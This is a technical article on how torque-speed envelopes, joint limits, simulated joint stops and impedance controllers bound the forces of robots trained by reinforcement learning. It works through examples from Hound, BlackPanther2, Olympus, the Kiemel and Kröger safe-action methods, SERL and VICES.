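Hound's reward had no term for the envelope, but the policy trained with the envelope still learned to command fewer torques outside it. Shin and colleagues counted the violations among the 160,000 torque commands in each training iteration. The share of violations was near zero early on, when the robot only had to move slowly, and rose as the target speeds increased. Across four random seeds, the share settled at a lower level with the envelope than without it.

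The reward's torque penalty used the applied torque, so it did not include the excess. Shin and colleagues attribute the effect to a different term, a penalty on abrupt changes in action, which depends on how much the joint targets change from one step to the next. This penalty grows with the size of a jump in the target, even if the motor can't deliver the torque.

We can apply Hound's reward weights to the example joint at 15 rad/s, where the torque limit is 50 N·m. If the last target commanded 30 N·m and the stiffness is 50 N·m/rad, the policy can reach the limit by moving the target 0.4 rad, ignoring the joint's movement between steps. Moving it 1.4 rad commands 100 N·m, but the motor still delivers only 50 N·m.

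| Change in target | Commanded torque | Applied torque | Torque penalty | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 rad | 50 N·m | 50 N·m | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 rad | 100 N·m | 50 N·m | 0.5 | 4.9 |

(The smoothness column covers only the first of Hound's two smoothness terms.)

The clip removes the benefit of the excess torque, which still incurs the smoothness penalty. Without the clip, the extra 50 N·m would make the simulated robot faster, and that gain could outweigh the penalty.

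This explanation is plausible, but Shin and colleagues did not count violations with the smoothness penalty removed. They report only that a policy trained without it made the real robot vibrate. The penalty is also an imperfect measure of excess torque because it penalizes only changes in the target, so a target that stays far beyond the limit incurs no penalty after the first jump.

A designer can directly penalise commanded torque that exceeds the limit. Isaac Lab's "applied_torque_limits" reward function does this by adding up the difference between commanded and applied torque. In the table above, that difference is 0 for the first action and 50 N·m for the second. The function doesn't work with implicit actuators, for which Isaac Lab can only estimate the torque. Isaac Lab's standard torque penalty squares the applied torque, so, like Hound's, it doesn't increase as the command goes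 further past the limit.

Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations* has a stricter option, a function that ends the episode as soon as the commanded and applied torques differ on any joint. This could do more harm than good for fast running. Hound's best policy operated at the edge of the envelope, and ending the episode at every clipped command would push a policy to stay well inside it.

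### A tighter envelope for faster running

The straight-line envelope overstates the available torque at very high speeds. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds two effects to it for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg quadruped with a 60 V supply.

The main one concerns how the motor uses its voltage. Most robot joints have brushless motors with three sets of windings. Engineers simplify the mathematics by describing the currents and voltages along two axes that turn with the rotor. Current on the q-axis produces torque. The d-axis lines up with the rotor's magnets, and the controller normally keeps its current at zero. The voltages are

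v_d = −N × ω × L × i_q

v_q = R × i_q + N × ω × ψ

where N is the number of pairs of magnetic poles, L the inductance of the windings and ψ the magnetic flux from the magnets. The second equation is the same voltage balance as before, with Nωψ as the back-EMF. Simple models stop there and treat v_d as zero because the d-axis has no current. But the first equation shows that the torque-producing current creates a voltage on the d-axis as well, and this voltage grows with speed.

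The driver has to supply both voltages from one battery, and they combine like the sides of a right triangle:

v_d² + v_q² ≤ (0.95 × V / √3)²

The factor of 0.95 is a safety margin. For a 60 V supply, the right-hand side is (32.9 V)². Suppose the back-EMF takes 25 V. The simple model then leaves 7.9 V to drive current through the windings. If the d-axis needs 15 V, however, the q-axis can have at most 29.3 V, which leaves 4.3 V and reduces the available torque by almost half.

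The other effect is magnetic saturation, which Tao and colleagues model as

applied torque = commanded torque × (1 − α × |commanded torque| / maximum torque)

They fitted α to measurements of the motor. If α were 0.2, the motor would fall 20% short at its maximum torque and 10% short at half that torque. Shin and colleagues had corrected for this loss on the robot by sending more current, but Tao and colleagues modeled it in the simulator so the policy could learn to work with it.

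They compared policies trained with three motor models: a rectangular torque-speed limit, a simple DC motor model without the d-axis voltage, and the full model. They also compared two ways of choosing target speeds in training. Their method keeps each new target within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed, while the alternative draws targets at random from the whole range. The last column shows how much the body pitched and rolled, relative to the full method.

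| Motor model in training | Target speeds | Top speed (m/s) | Body motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Random | 9.4 | 0.876 |
| Rectangle | Near current speed | 11.0 | 1.212 |
| Simple DC motor | Near current speed | 11.7 | 1.070 |
| Full model | Random | 11.0 | 1.452 |
| Full model | Near current speed | 12.4 | 1.000 |

The simple DC model recovered half of the 1.4 m/s lost with the rectangle, and the two added effects recovered the rest. Tao and colleagues explain the loss much as Shin's team does. A policy trained with the rectangle learns to use torque the motor can't produce. When the real limit cuts that torque, the robot lacks power and its body starts to pitch back and forth near top speed.

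These top speeds all come from simulation, whereas Shin and colleagues ran their comparison on hardware. Tao and colleagues trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, under what they call "realistic dynamic constraints". If those constraints include the full motor model, as seems likely, the policy trained on that model had an advantage. The results would then show that a mismatch between training and testing reduces speed, but not that the full model matches the real motor most closely.

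The hardware results support the model less directly. BlackPanther2 reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors, where it ran 100 metres in 11.67 seconds. Tao and colleagues believe this is a world record for a four-legged robot. The robot's measured torques and speeds outdoors closely matched the simulation, even near the motors' limits. But the team reports no hardware runs with the simpler models, so it's unclear how much of the speed came from the full model. The robot's light weight and springy joints may also have helped.

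A motor's torque-speed envelope also depends on its control software. Tao and colleagues suggest flux weakening, which uses d-axis current to counteract the magnets' field and reduce the back-EMF. This would extend the envelope at high speed without changing the hardware, and a simulator would then need the new envelope.

### Temperature and battery voltage

The envelopes so far assume a fixed resistance and a fixed supply voltage. Neither stays constant while a robot is working.

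Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree Celsius, according to Google DeepMind. If the windings of the example joint warm by 80 degrees, their resistance rises from 0.9 to 1.18 Ω, and the torque available at 15 rad/s falls from 50 to 38 N·m. Heat also limits how long a motor can sustain high torque. A motor's short-term current limit is typically 5 to 10 times the current it can carry indefinitely, so a single maximum torque has to be a compromise between the short-term and continuous limits.

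Battery voltage can change much faster. When the motors draw a large current, the battery's internal resistance reduces the voltage it delivers, an effect known as sag. Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, included sag in their simulation of MicroDuck, a two-legged robot that is 25 cm tall and weighs 800 g. Their formula is

effective voltage = battery voltage − 0.1 × total current

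with a minimum of 6 V, where the total covers all 14 motors. Starting from 7.4 V, each motor has a peak torque of 0.963 N·m. Under full load, the voltage drops to 6 V and the peak torque to 0.781 N·m, a reduction of 19%.

This figure is a calculation, and Singh and Makhabel ran all their experiments in simulation. It also depends on the model's 6 V minimum. Without that minimum, the formula would give about 4.9 V and a 33% loss if all 14 motors stalled at once. The absolute torques are also doubtful because the paper gives a stall torque of only 0.60 N·m at 6 V for the same motor. The percentage is more reliable because it depends only on the ratio of the two voltages.

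The percentage of torque lost at standstill can understate the loss when the joint is moving. If the supply of the 60 V example joint sags by 19%, to 48.6 V, the joint can still produce its full 100 N·m at rest, because the current limit restricts torque there. At 15 rad/s, the back-EMF takes up 45 V, and the remaining 3.6 V produces 12 N·m, compared with 50 N·m before the sag.

Small motors with a current limit behave in the same way. The documentation of BAM, the motor model that Singh and Makhabel used, gives an example limit of 1.75 A for MicroDuck's type of motor. With that limit and the paper's constants, a voltage sag to 6 V would not reduce the torque at standstill, but the motor would start to lose torque at 3.0 rad/s instead of 6.8 rad/s.

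Because of sag, the torque available to one leg also depends on how hard the other leg is working. A separate envelope for each joint cannot represent this dependence, a cap on the whole robot's power, or a shutdown triggered by excess current. MicroDuck's policy doesn't receive the battery voltage as an input. Singh and Makhabel instead varied the starting voltage between 6.5 and 8.2 V across the simulated robots, so the policy had to learn a gait that works throughout that range.

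Singh and Makhabel also tried to make MicroDuck jump. They revised the reward over four rounds of training, but the robot never left the ground. They calculated that its legs could push with 1.53 times its weight over 3 cm, enough for a hop of about 1.6 cm if the force stayed constant. They attribute the failure partly to the motors losing torque as the joints speed up, which no change to the reward can fix. They did not separately calculate the best jump the motors allow, so the training may also have missed a small jump that was physically possible.

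## Joint position and velocity limits

Engineers use joint limits to restrict how far and how fast a joint can turn, because a torque limit only restricts how hard it can push. The term "joint limits" covers at least five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Target clamp | Software ahead of the low-level controller | Keeps the requested angle inside the range |
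| Penalty | The reward, during training | Lowers the reward when the joint nears or passes a set angle |
| Simulated stop | The physics engine | Pushes the joint back with a constraint force |
| Mechanical stop | The robot's structure | Blocks the joint when two solid parts meet |
| Firmware stop | The robot's motor drives | Cuts the torque, brakes the joint or halts the robot |

A designer may enter the same two angles for all five, but the joint behaves differently under each. When the policy is transferred to the robot, a mechanical stop, a firmware stop or both replace the simulated stop.

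### Why a clamped target does not bound the joint

A target clamp restricts only the controller's target angle, so the joint itself can still move past the limit. Suppose a PD controller has a stiffness of 50 N·m/rad, and software clamps its target at the joint's upper limit. If an outside load pushes the joint outward with 10 N·m, the joint comes to rest 0.2 rad (11 degrees) past the limit, where the controller's torque balances the load. A stiffness of 200 N·m/rad would reduce this to 0.05 rad.

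Momentum can also carry the joint past. With the target at the limit, the spring pulls the joint toward the limit and starts to slow it only on the far side. Suppose the joint swings a leg with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m² through the limit at 3 rad/s. Ignoring damping, the spring stops it after

speed × √(inertia / stiffness) = 3 × √(0.5 / 50) = 0.3 rad

Ground contact can apply more torque than the motor can produce, so a hard landing can bend an ankle regardless of its target position. Clamping the target is still useful because it keeps the controller itself from driving the joint into its stop. MuJoCo's documentation notes that position-controlled actuators usually need clamping.

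### Stopping distance

A joint stays inside its range only if it has room to stop. At a constant deceleration a, a joint moving at speed v turns through v²/(2a) before it comes to rest, so it can stop in time only while

v² / (2a) ≤ remaining range

The deceleration is the braking torque divided by the inertia. If the motor can brake the same leg with 30 N·m, the deceleration is 60 rad/s².

| Speed (rad/s) | Stopping distance |
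|---|---|
| 3 | 0.075 rad (4°) |
| 6 | 0.3 rad (17°) |
| 12 | 1.2 rad (69°) |

Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a fixed margin works only up to a certain speed. A penalty that begins 0.1 rad before the stop leaves this joint enough room to brake from 3.5 rad/s. At higher speeds, the joint can be unable to stop in time even before it reaches the penalised zone.

The formula also describes the best case. If a load pushes the joint toward the stop with 10 N·m, only 20 N·m is left for braking, and the stopping distance at 6 rad/s rises from 0.3 to 0.45 rad. A 50 Hz policy that brakes one step late adds 0.12 rad. If the deceleration rises linearly to its full value over 0.1 seconds, the joint needs about 0.58 rad to stop, nearly twice the original distance.

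### Simulated stops in MuJoCo and PhysX

In MuJoCo, every joint stop is at least slightly soft. The engine compares the joint's angle with the nearer limit and, once the joint reaches it, blends two accelerations:

acceleration = d × a_ref + (1 − d) × a_free

Here a_free is the acceleration the joint would have without the stop, and a_ref is the acceleration a spring and damper would give it when pulling it back into range. The blend is approximate when several constraints interact. MuJoCo requires the impedance d to be greater than 0 and less than 1. A value of 1 would make the stop perfectly hard, but users can set d close enough to 1 that the difference is hardly noticeable.

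The stop therefore yields under a steady load. With a constant impedance, the joint comes to rest past its limit by

overshoot = a_free × (1 − d) / stiffness

Suppose d is 0.9 and the stiffness is 2,500 per second squared. If the example motor presses the leg into the stop with 30 N·m, a_free is 60 rad/s² and the overshoot is 0.0024 rad (0.14 degrees). With a load that would accelerate the joint at 1,000 rad/s², the overshoot is 0.04 rad (2.3 degrees). Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* describes how Newton passes a user's joint-limit stiffness and damping directly to MuJoCo in this format.

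PhysX has two kinds of joint. Joints between ordinary rigid bodies have hard limits by default, according to NVIDIA's *Joints*. Motion stops at the limit, or bounces if the user has set a bounce coefficient. Giving the limit a stiffness makes it act like a spring. Robots normally use articulation joints, which PhysX simulates together as one mechanism. For these, NVIDIA's *PxArticulationLimit* lists only a lower and an upper angle, with no spring settings.

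Hard limits can still fail in PhysX, because it solves constraints one at a time, making several passes over them in each time step. NVIDIA gives the example of a two-part finger pressing down on a fixed box. The outer joint has a limit meant to stop it bending backwards, and the inner joint's PD drive is stiff enough to reach its target in one step. In every pass, the drive restores the downward motion, the limit straightens the finger, and the contact then stops the fingertip and bends the outer joint backwards. Because the contact is solved last, the joint ends the step past its limit, and adding more passes only repeats the pattern. NVIDIA recommends a weaker drive or a shorter time step.

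In other cases, more solver iterations do help. In *Simulation disrespecting joint limits*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the user mccunnj described a 24-joint robot in a 2023 version of Isaac Sim. The training code clamped every target to the joint's range, but the ankles still bent past their limits when the feet pressed against the ground. An NVIDIA employee suspected that the solver had too few iterations and suggested 32. The violations persisted at 32, but became minor after mccunnj raised the count to 128 and made the ankle parts 100 times heavier. The thread closed before anyone established the cause.

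Impacts can have the same effect. Unity's *[PhysX] Articulation joint Motion*, a bug report from 2020–2021, describes a simulated robot arm whose base spun out of control when a user fired spheres at it, even though the joint was limited. Unity marked the report "Won't Fix". A policy trained in such a simulator may learn to rely on postures that the real robot cannot reach, so it is worth checking joint angles against their limits during training, as mccunnj's code did.

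### Speed limits and their hidden brake

PhysX can also cap a joint's speed. According to NVIDIA's *Physx Joint Schema*, the solver enforces the cap by applying impulses at the joint. The default cap is a million degrees per second, which is effectively no limit.

The motor does not produce these impulses, so they can exceed what it can deliver. Suppose an impact spins the example joint to 8 rad/s and the cap is 5 rad/s. Removing the excess in one physics step of 0.005 seconds takes a torque of 0.5 × 3 / 0.005 = 300 N·m, ten times the motor's limit. The real robot has no such mechanism, so the leg would keep swinging until the motor slowed it.

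A joint's speed cap may be set for reasons unrelated to the robot's motors. NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* recommends a cap to keep the simulation stable early in training, when untrained policies move the joints violently. It suggests 200 to 300 degrees per second (3.5 to 5.2 rad/s), which it describes as generous. The 60 V joint in the previous section could reach 20 rad/s, so training under this cap would leave out most of that joint's speed range.

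A speed cap can also weaken a position limit. PhysX normally applies the cap after the position limit, and NVIDIA warns that the cap may undo the limit's correction.

### Stops as free supports and brakes

A policy could learn to use a simulated joint stop as a support. Suppose a crouching robot puts 45 N·m on a knee whose motor can supply only 30 N·m. The motor cannot hold the crouch, but if the knee folds until it reaches its stop, the constraint force can carry the whole load. A penalty on motor torque does not include that force, so leaning on the stop can increase the reward.

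A simulated joint stop can also act as a brake. The example leg has 9 joules of kinetic energy at 6 rad/s, and its motor needs 0.3 rad to absorb it. A stiff simulated stop might absorb it in 0.01 rad, with an average torque of 900 N·m. A policy rewarded for speed would then have no reason to slow the leg before it hits the stop. This is an inference from how simulated stops work, not an observed failure.

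A sturdy mechanical stop could also support the crouching robot. The impact is more dangerous, because a real stop that halted the leg in the same distance would transmit the same 900 N·m through its own mounting, the leg and perhaps the gearbox. The simulation records no damage, and PhysX's articulation joints cannot break. A firmware stop that relies on the motor could not hold 45 N·m or halt the leg in less than 0.3 rad, and it might trigger a protective stop of the whole robot.

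A reward function can discourage both habits by penalising joints that pass a soft limit set inside the stop, as Isaac Lab's does. The penalty has to outweigh the reward the policy gains from using the stop.

### Olympus: a braking rule only in simulation

*Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (Olsen and Alexis, 2026) presents policies trained for Olympus, a 14.5 kg four-legged robot designed to jump on Mars. One policy turns the body in mid-air by swinging the legs. With little to push against, the legs can move extremely fast, so the team restricted them in several ways.

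A safety filter kept the joint targets within angle limits, both in simulation and on the robot. Two of the motors in each leg drive a shared linkage, so the filter also limited the sum of their angles. The reward penalised the squared difference between the requested and filtered targets, so the angle limits were explicit in the reward as well as embedded in the filter. A torque cap of 12 N·m also applied in simulation and on the robot.

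The braking rule applied only in simulation. Once a joint exceeded a set speed, the simulator allowed only torques that opposed its motion. Unlike PhysX's speed cap, this rule never requires more torque than the motor can produce, so software on the robot could also have enforced it. Olsen and Alexis describe the control architecture as identical in simulation and on hardware, but they do not explain why they left the rule out on the robot.

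If a command produced no driving torque in simulation, the policy had no reason to avoid it. Without the rule, that command could keep accelerating the real leg, although the motor's torque-speed envelope and the 12 N·m cap would still limit the acceleration.

The hardware tests do not show whether the missing rule matters, because the legs may seldom have moved fast enough for it to act. Olsen and Alexis mounted Olympus on a floating platform that let it turn about one axis at a time. The platform was unstable, so they slowed the legs by averaging over 20 samples. A 90-degree roll took 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.96 seconds in simulation without the averaging. Simulations with equivalent averaging gave times similar to the real ones.

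For the pitch tests, in which the platform obstructed the legs, the team trained a separate policy with hip movement limited to 5 degrees either way. The tighter limit applied during training, before the policy ran on the robot.

### Actions that always leave a valid next action

Another approach builds the stopping-distance condition into the meaning of each action. In the method of Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, the network outputs a number m between −1 and 1 for each joint. Before every decision, software calculates the lowest and highest accelerations that the joint can safely have at the next step. It then converts m into an acceleration:

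a = a_min + (1 + m) / 2 × (a_max − a_min)

If a joint is approaching its limit and the safe acceleration range is −60 to 20 rad/s², an output of 1 gives 20 rad/s² and an output of 0 gives −20 rad/s². Different outputs between −1 and 1 give different accelerations unless the safe range is a single value, so the method largely avoids action aliasing.

Finding a_max is difficult because an acceleration can be harmless during the next step and still make a later violation unavoidable. Kiemel and Kröger therefore look for the highest acceleration after which the joint, braking as hard as its limits allow, reaches the end of its range at zero speed. Their calculation includes a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and accounts for the network being able to change its output only at fixed intervals. Reflexxes, an existing motion library that assumes continuous control, exceeded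 the position and speed limits when they used it with ten decisions per second.

They tested the method on a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm, rewarded for moving as fast as possible. For comparison, they trained policies with a "hard" penalty, which cut the reward to zero after a violation, and with a "soft" one, which reduced it gradually once a joint passed half its maximum position or speed. Each row of the table covers 1,000 trajectories.

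| Method | Decisions per second | Trajectories with a violation | Average speed (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe accelerations | 240 | 0% | 0.91 |
| Soft penalty | 240 | 8.0% | 0.51 |
| Hard penalty | 240 | 52.7% | 0.71 |
| Safe accelerations | 20 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Soft penalty | 20 | 1.2% | 0.44 |
| Hard penalty | 20 | 41.5% | 0.58 |

The speed comparison puts soft penalties at a disadvantage, because the best solution swings every joint between its limits and the penalty applies to most of that movement. The difference would probably be smaller for a task performed in the middle of the range. The violation rates are stronger evidence against soft penalties, since even the cautious policies trained with them sometimes exceeded the limits.

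The method guarantees that the planned trajectory stays within its position, speed, acceleration and jerk limits. A separate controller must then follow that trajectory, and on the KUKA arm this controller smoothed out rapid changes in acceleration. The guarantee also assumes that the motors can deliver the planned accelerations. The torque required depends on the arm's posture, its load and the movement of its other joints, which the method does not account for. The method also does not prevent collisions.

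### Adding torque limits and collisions

*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) addresses both gaps by checking a complete plan for stopping. At each decision, the software converts the network's output into a motion as before, adds a braking movement that brings the whole robot to rest, and runs the result in a physics simulator. If there is no collision or excessive torque, the robot carries out the next step of the motion. Otherwise, it follows the braking movement that passed the check at an earlier step. The robot starts at rest and never makes a new move without a tested way to stop, so it always has a safe option.

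Their main collision test used ARMAR-6, a simulated humanoid that had to reach as many target points as possible in eight seconds.

| Collision check | Targets reached | Episodes with a collision | Decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.57 | 64.8% | – |
| Added after training | 14.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Used throughout | 16.08 | 0% | 9.1% |

Training with the check recovered about a third of the lost performance and cut the overrides by more than half, so the policy had learned to avoid many of the forbidden motions. In a separate test with one industrial arm's torque limits reduced by 40%, the arm exceeded those limits in 52.3% of episodes without a torque check and in none with it. The number of targets it reached fell from 8.90 to 8.20.

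These zeros depend on an accurate simulator. The torque check needs correct masses and inertias. The tests used the same physics engine as the check, so they confirm the method's logic more than its accuracy on a real arm. Kiemel and Kröger suggest setting the torque limits below the manufacturer's values to allow for errors. Even in simulation, some arms came within 0.2 cm of an obstacle or another arm despite a required clearance of 1 cm, partly because the check sampled the motion only 100 times a second.

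The method also assumes that the position and shape of every obstacle are known and that none of them moves unpredictably. The check must finish before the next decision. With both checks, processing eight seconds of motion took at most 1.59 seconds for a single industrial arm, but up to 12.88 seconds for a four-armed version of ARMAR-6, which is too slow for real-time control.

After training, Kiemel and Kröger ran the policy on a real KUKA arm and turned a monitor so that it blocked the arm's path. The arm braked before reaching the monitor, but only because the software had the monitor's new position. In a follow-up the same year, they trained robots to follow a given path as quickly as possible, a task for which this method can generate random, collision-free practice trajectories. In 2026, Muraccioli and colleagues tested a filter with the same aim. It uses control barrier functions,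 which reduce the speed at which a joint may approach its limit as it gets closer.

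## Position and impedance controllers as limits on force

A robot can stay inside its joint limits and still push too hard. The low-level controller turns the gap between the target and the measured position into force, which increases with the size of the gap and the stiffness of the controller. Choosing the gains and the action range therefore also sets a limit on force.

### Stiffness and action scale

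If a PD controller's position error has a maximum, so does its spring torque:

maximum spring torque = stiffness × maximum position error

For a joint at rest at its default angle, the maximum error is the farthest the policy can move the target. Menlo's *Simulation Training Environment*, which documents how the Asimov robot's legs learn to walk, gives the rule

action scale = 0.30 × torque limit / stiffness

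An output of 1 moves the target by one action scale. The action scale times the stiffness is 30% of the torque limit, so an output of 1 commands that much torque when the joint is at rest in the default pose, whatever its stiffness. For example, a joint with a stiffness of 50 N·m/rad and a torque limit of 30 N·m has an action scale of 0.18 rad, and an output of 1 commands 9 N·m.

Several humanoid projects from 2026 use 0.25 instead of 0.30. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) takes the rule from an earlier method, BeyondMimic. *HumanX* (2026) and *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* also use it. Under this rule, an output of 1 corresponds to the same fraction of available torque at the hip and at the wrist.

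The alternative is to use one action scale for every joint, such as the 0.5 rad in *Fiatlux*. With a stiffness of 50 N·m/rad, a policy output of 1 commands 25 N·m. That may suit a knee, but it is five times the limit of a wrist motor rated at 5 N·m, so the torque clip has to remove the excess. *ZEST* uses larger scales for the hips and knees than for the head and wrists, because the hips and knees need more torque beyond what plain tracking provides.

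The commanded torque can exceed the 30% figure. Many walking tasks don't clip the policy's outputs, and an output of 4 corresponds to 120% of peak torque. As with the 0.25 rule, a load that moves the joint also changes the torque. Stiffness cancels out of the scaling rule, but it determines the size of this change. Pushing the joint 0.1 rad farther from its target adds 5 N·m at a stiffness of 50 N·m/rad and 10 N·m at 100 N·m/rad.

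### Gains that are too low or too high

A low force bound also limits what the robot can do. Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, trained policies to move simulated human bodies so that they reproduce both a recorded motion and the measured forces under the feet. They proved that a joint at its reference angle can produce the torque a motion requires only if

stiffness ≥ largest torque required / action scale

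If the stiffness is below that value, the policy must either let the joint drift from the recorded motion to get enough torque or follow the motion with too little torque. In the running simulations, the standard fixed stiffness was too low at the knee and ankle in up to half the frames when the foot was on the ground.

Damping has an upper limit, which depends on timing. A simulated controller commonly computes the damping torque from the current speed and holds it for one time step, h. For a free joint with inertia I, damping D and speed ω, ignoring the spring, the speed after one step is

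ω × (1 − D × h / I)

If D × h / I exceeds 2, the joint reverses direction and moves faster than before. The next step reverses it again, and the torque soon alternates between its positive and negative limits. The damping D must therefore stay below 2I/h. For an inertia I of 0.02 kg·m², the maximum damping is 20 N·m·s/rad with a time step h of 0.002 seconds and 8 N·m·s/rad with a step of 0.005 seconds.

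A foot in the air has far less inertia than a leg that carries the body, so damping that is stable on the ground can be unstable during a step. Jammot and Özdil found that their standard ankle damping exceeded the stability limit in every frame of the swing phase. Raising the gains or the damping as a precaution can therefore drive the motor to its torque limit.

### The impedance law for a hand

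For a robot arm, the important force is usually the one at the hand. An impedance controller makes the hand behave as if a spring and damper connected it to a target pose:

F = k_p × (x_target − x) − k_d × v

Here x is the hand's position, v its velocity, k_p the stiffness in newtons per metre and k_d the damping. A similar law covers rotation. The arm has no motor at the hand, so the controller must convert F into joint torques. The Jacobian J relates joint speeds to hand velocity, v = J × q̇. The power the joints supply must equal the power delivered at the hand:

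τᵀ q̇ = Fᵀ v = Fᵀ J q̇

This holds for every possible set of joint speeds only if

τ = Jᵀ F

The controller sends these torques to the motors, along with torques that cancel gravity and the effects of the arm's motion. If a wall blocks the hand, v is zero and the hand presses on the wall with a force equal to k_p times its distance from the target behind the wall.

Some controllers also multiply the bracketed terms by Λ, the effective mass of the arm as felt at the hand:

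F = Λ × [k_p × (x_target − x) − k_d × v]

The gains then set an acceleration that is the same in every posture, but the force against a wall depends on the arm's effective mass, which changes with posture. With k_p at 150 per second squared and a target 5 cm away, an effective mass of 2 kg gives 15 N and one of 4 kg gives 30 N. A designer who wants a fixed force limit with this version has to allow for the posture with the largest effective mass.

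### SERL: clipping the target inside the fast loop

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds the force limit into the controller. It is a software package for training a real robot arm by reinforcement learning without a simulator. The policy picks a new target 10 times a second, and an impedance controller tracks it 1,000 times a second, so each action lasts for 100 controller updates. Without the limit, a bad action could put the target well inside a table, and the arm would press harder and harder toward it.

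Lower gains would reduce the force but also the accuracy. Luo and colleagues instead limit the error e between the target and the hand. At every controller update, the software moves any target that is more than Δ from the hand back to a distance of Δ. They give the resulting limit on the spring and damper as

k_p × Δ + 2 × k_d × Δ × f

where f is the controller's frequency. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a Δ of 5 mm, chosen here as an illustration, the spring contributes at most 10 N.

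In theory, the damping term can be much larger. SERL's control law damps changes in the error, and the error can change by at most 2Δ in one update, from Δ on one side of the hand to Δ on the other. Dividing by the update time of 1/f gives a maximum rate of 2Δf, or 10 m/s in the example. A damping of 100 N·s/m would then add up to 1,000 N.

That would require the target to jump across the hand within a millisecond, but SERL smooths the target before clipping it. When the hand presses steadily on a table, the clip holds the error at 5 mm. A constant error produces no damping force, so the hand pushes with close to 10 N.

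The formula does not cover impact. A hand with an effective mass of 3 kg moving at 0.5 m/s has 0.375 J of kinetic energy, and a surface that stops it within 1 mm exerts an average force of 375 N. The clip limits how hard the controller pushes after the impact.

### Why SERL does not clip the action

Clipping the policy's action to Δ would also limit the force, but it would slow the arm everywhere, even in empty space. At 10 actions a second and 5 mm per action, crossing 25 cm takes at least 50 actions. Delicate parts need a far smaller Δ, and Luo and colleagues mention micrometres for circuit boards with fragile pins. At 50 micrometres, the same trip would take at least 5,000 actions, or more than eight minutes, and the policy would have to learn from very long episodes in which each action barely moves the arm.

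In the fast loop, the limit moves with the hand. Each time the hand advances, the target may advance too, up to Δ ahead. Over the M updates in one policy step, the clip allows a total movement of M × Δ, so it does not block free motion as long as

M × Δ ≥ |a|max

where |a|max is the largest action. With M at 100, a Δ of 5 mm allows up to 0.5 m per policy step, and a Δ of 50 micrometres allows 5 mm.

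This condition is necessary but not sufficient for fast motion. Moving 0.5 m in 0.1 s requires an average speed of 5 m/s, but a spring limited to 10 N accelerates a 3 kg effective mass at 3.3 m/s², which moves it less than 2 cm from rest in that time. A low force limit therefore also slows the arm in free space, though much less than clipping the action would. Luo and colleagues show a controller log in which the clip limited a command to move into a hard surface but not a fast movement through free space.

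Another option is to stop the robot when a force sensor reading reaches a threshold. Such sensors are noisy and hard to calibrate, and it is not obvious how the robot should move afterward without disrupting the policy's learning.

SERL's policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on each of three tasks: inserting a connector into a circuit board, routing a cable and moving an object between bins. Training took 20 minutes for the first task and 31 for the second. A group at the University of Washington then used the software for a peg-insertion task and also reached 100 out of 100. Luo and colleagues call the clip crucial for contact-rich tasks, but they report no training runs without it, so the success rates are evidence only for the whole system. Because the policy trains on the real arm, it learns with the same controller it will use later, including the friction and delays.

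### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

SERL uses fixed gains, but in an older approach the policy sets them. *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee et al., 2019) proposed VICES, in which the network outputs a hand movement and a stiffness for each direction 20 times a second. A robot wiping a table can then be soft when pressing into the surface and stiff when moving along it.

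"Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space" compares VICES with policies that output joint torques, speeds or positions, and with controllers that move the robot's hand at a fixed low, medium or high stiffness. In a simulated door-opening task, the low setting was too weak to overcome the door's friction. The high setting opened the door but pushed harder than necessary. The medium setting learned faster than VICES because its designers had in effect already chosen the right stiffness.

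VICES did better than the alternatives at wiping a table of unknown height. Its policies pressed with a mean force of 28 N, below the real arm's 40 N payload, while the others pressed harder or too lightly to wipe. The training reward penalised forces above 40 N, so this result depends on that penalty as well as on the controller. The mean can also hide brief peaks in force.

The team then ran the best policy on a real arm, without using a force sensor to guide it. It wiped the board in 8 of 10 trials. In one failure, the arm moved abruptly and triggered the safety mechanism, which stopped the robot when the force exceeded its payload.

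Variable stiffness makes force harder to limit. With fixed gains, designers know the largest product of stiffness and position error in advance. When the policy sets both the stiffness and the target position, the only guaranteed bound is the highest stiffness it may choose times the distance to the farthest target it may set. Making that bound low enough to be safe everywhere removes much of the freedom that made variable stiffness useful.

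### Protecting the rest of the arm

Limiting the force at the hand does not protect the rest of the arm. A VICES policy chooses where the hand goes and the controller computes the joint torques, so the policy does not directly control how the rest of the arm moves. *RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Shaw, Abbatematteo and Konidaris, 2021) addresses this with a controller called RMP-VICES, which combines spring-and-damper control of the hand with rules that keep joints inside their limits and slow any part of the arm that approaches an obstacle.

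Each rule has a weight in the final command. The obstacle rule's weight is the square of the approach speed divided by the fourth power of the distance, so halving the distance makes the weight 16 times as large. The weight is zero for a part that is moving away. The rule adds damping but does not push the arm back, because repulsion can trap an arm between obstacles.

Shaw and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint arm with and without these rules. During training, RMP-VICES reduced collisions by 40% when opening a door and by 55% when pushing a block, and cut joint-limit violations by more than 90% in all three tasks. They then placed two new obstacles at random in each scene and ran 100 episodes per task with the best policy of each type.

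| Task | Collisions, VICES | Collisions, RMP-VICES | Joint-limit violations, VICES | Joint-limit violations, RMP-VICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a path | 56 | 25 | 44 | 22 |
| Opening a door | 61 | 5 | 36 | 11 |
| Pushing a block | 93 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

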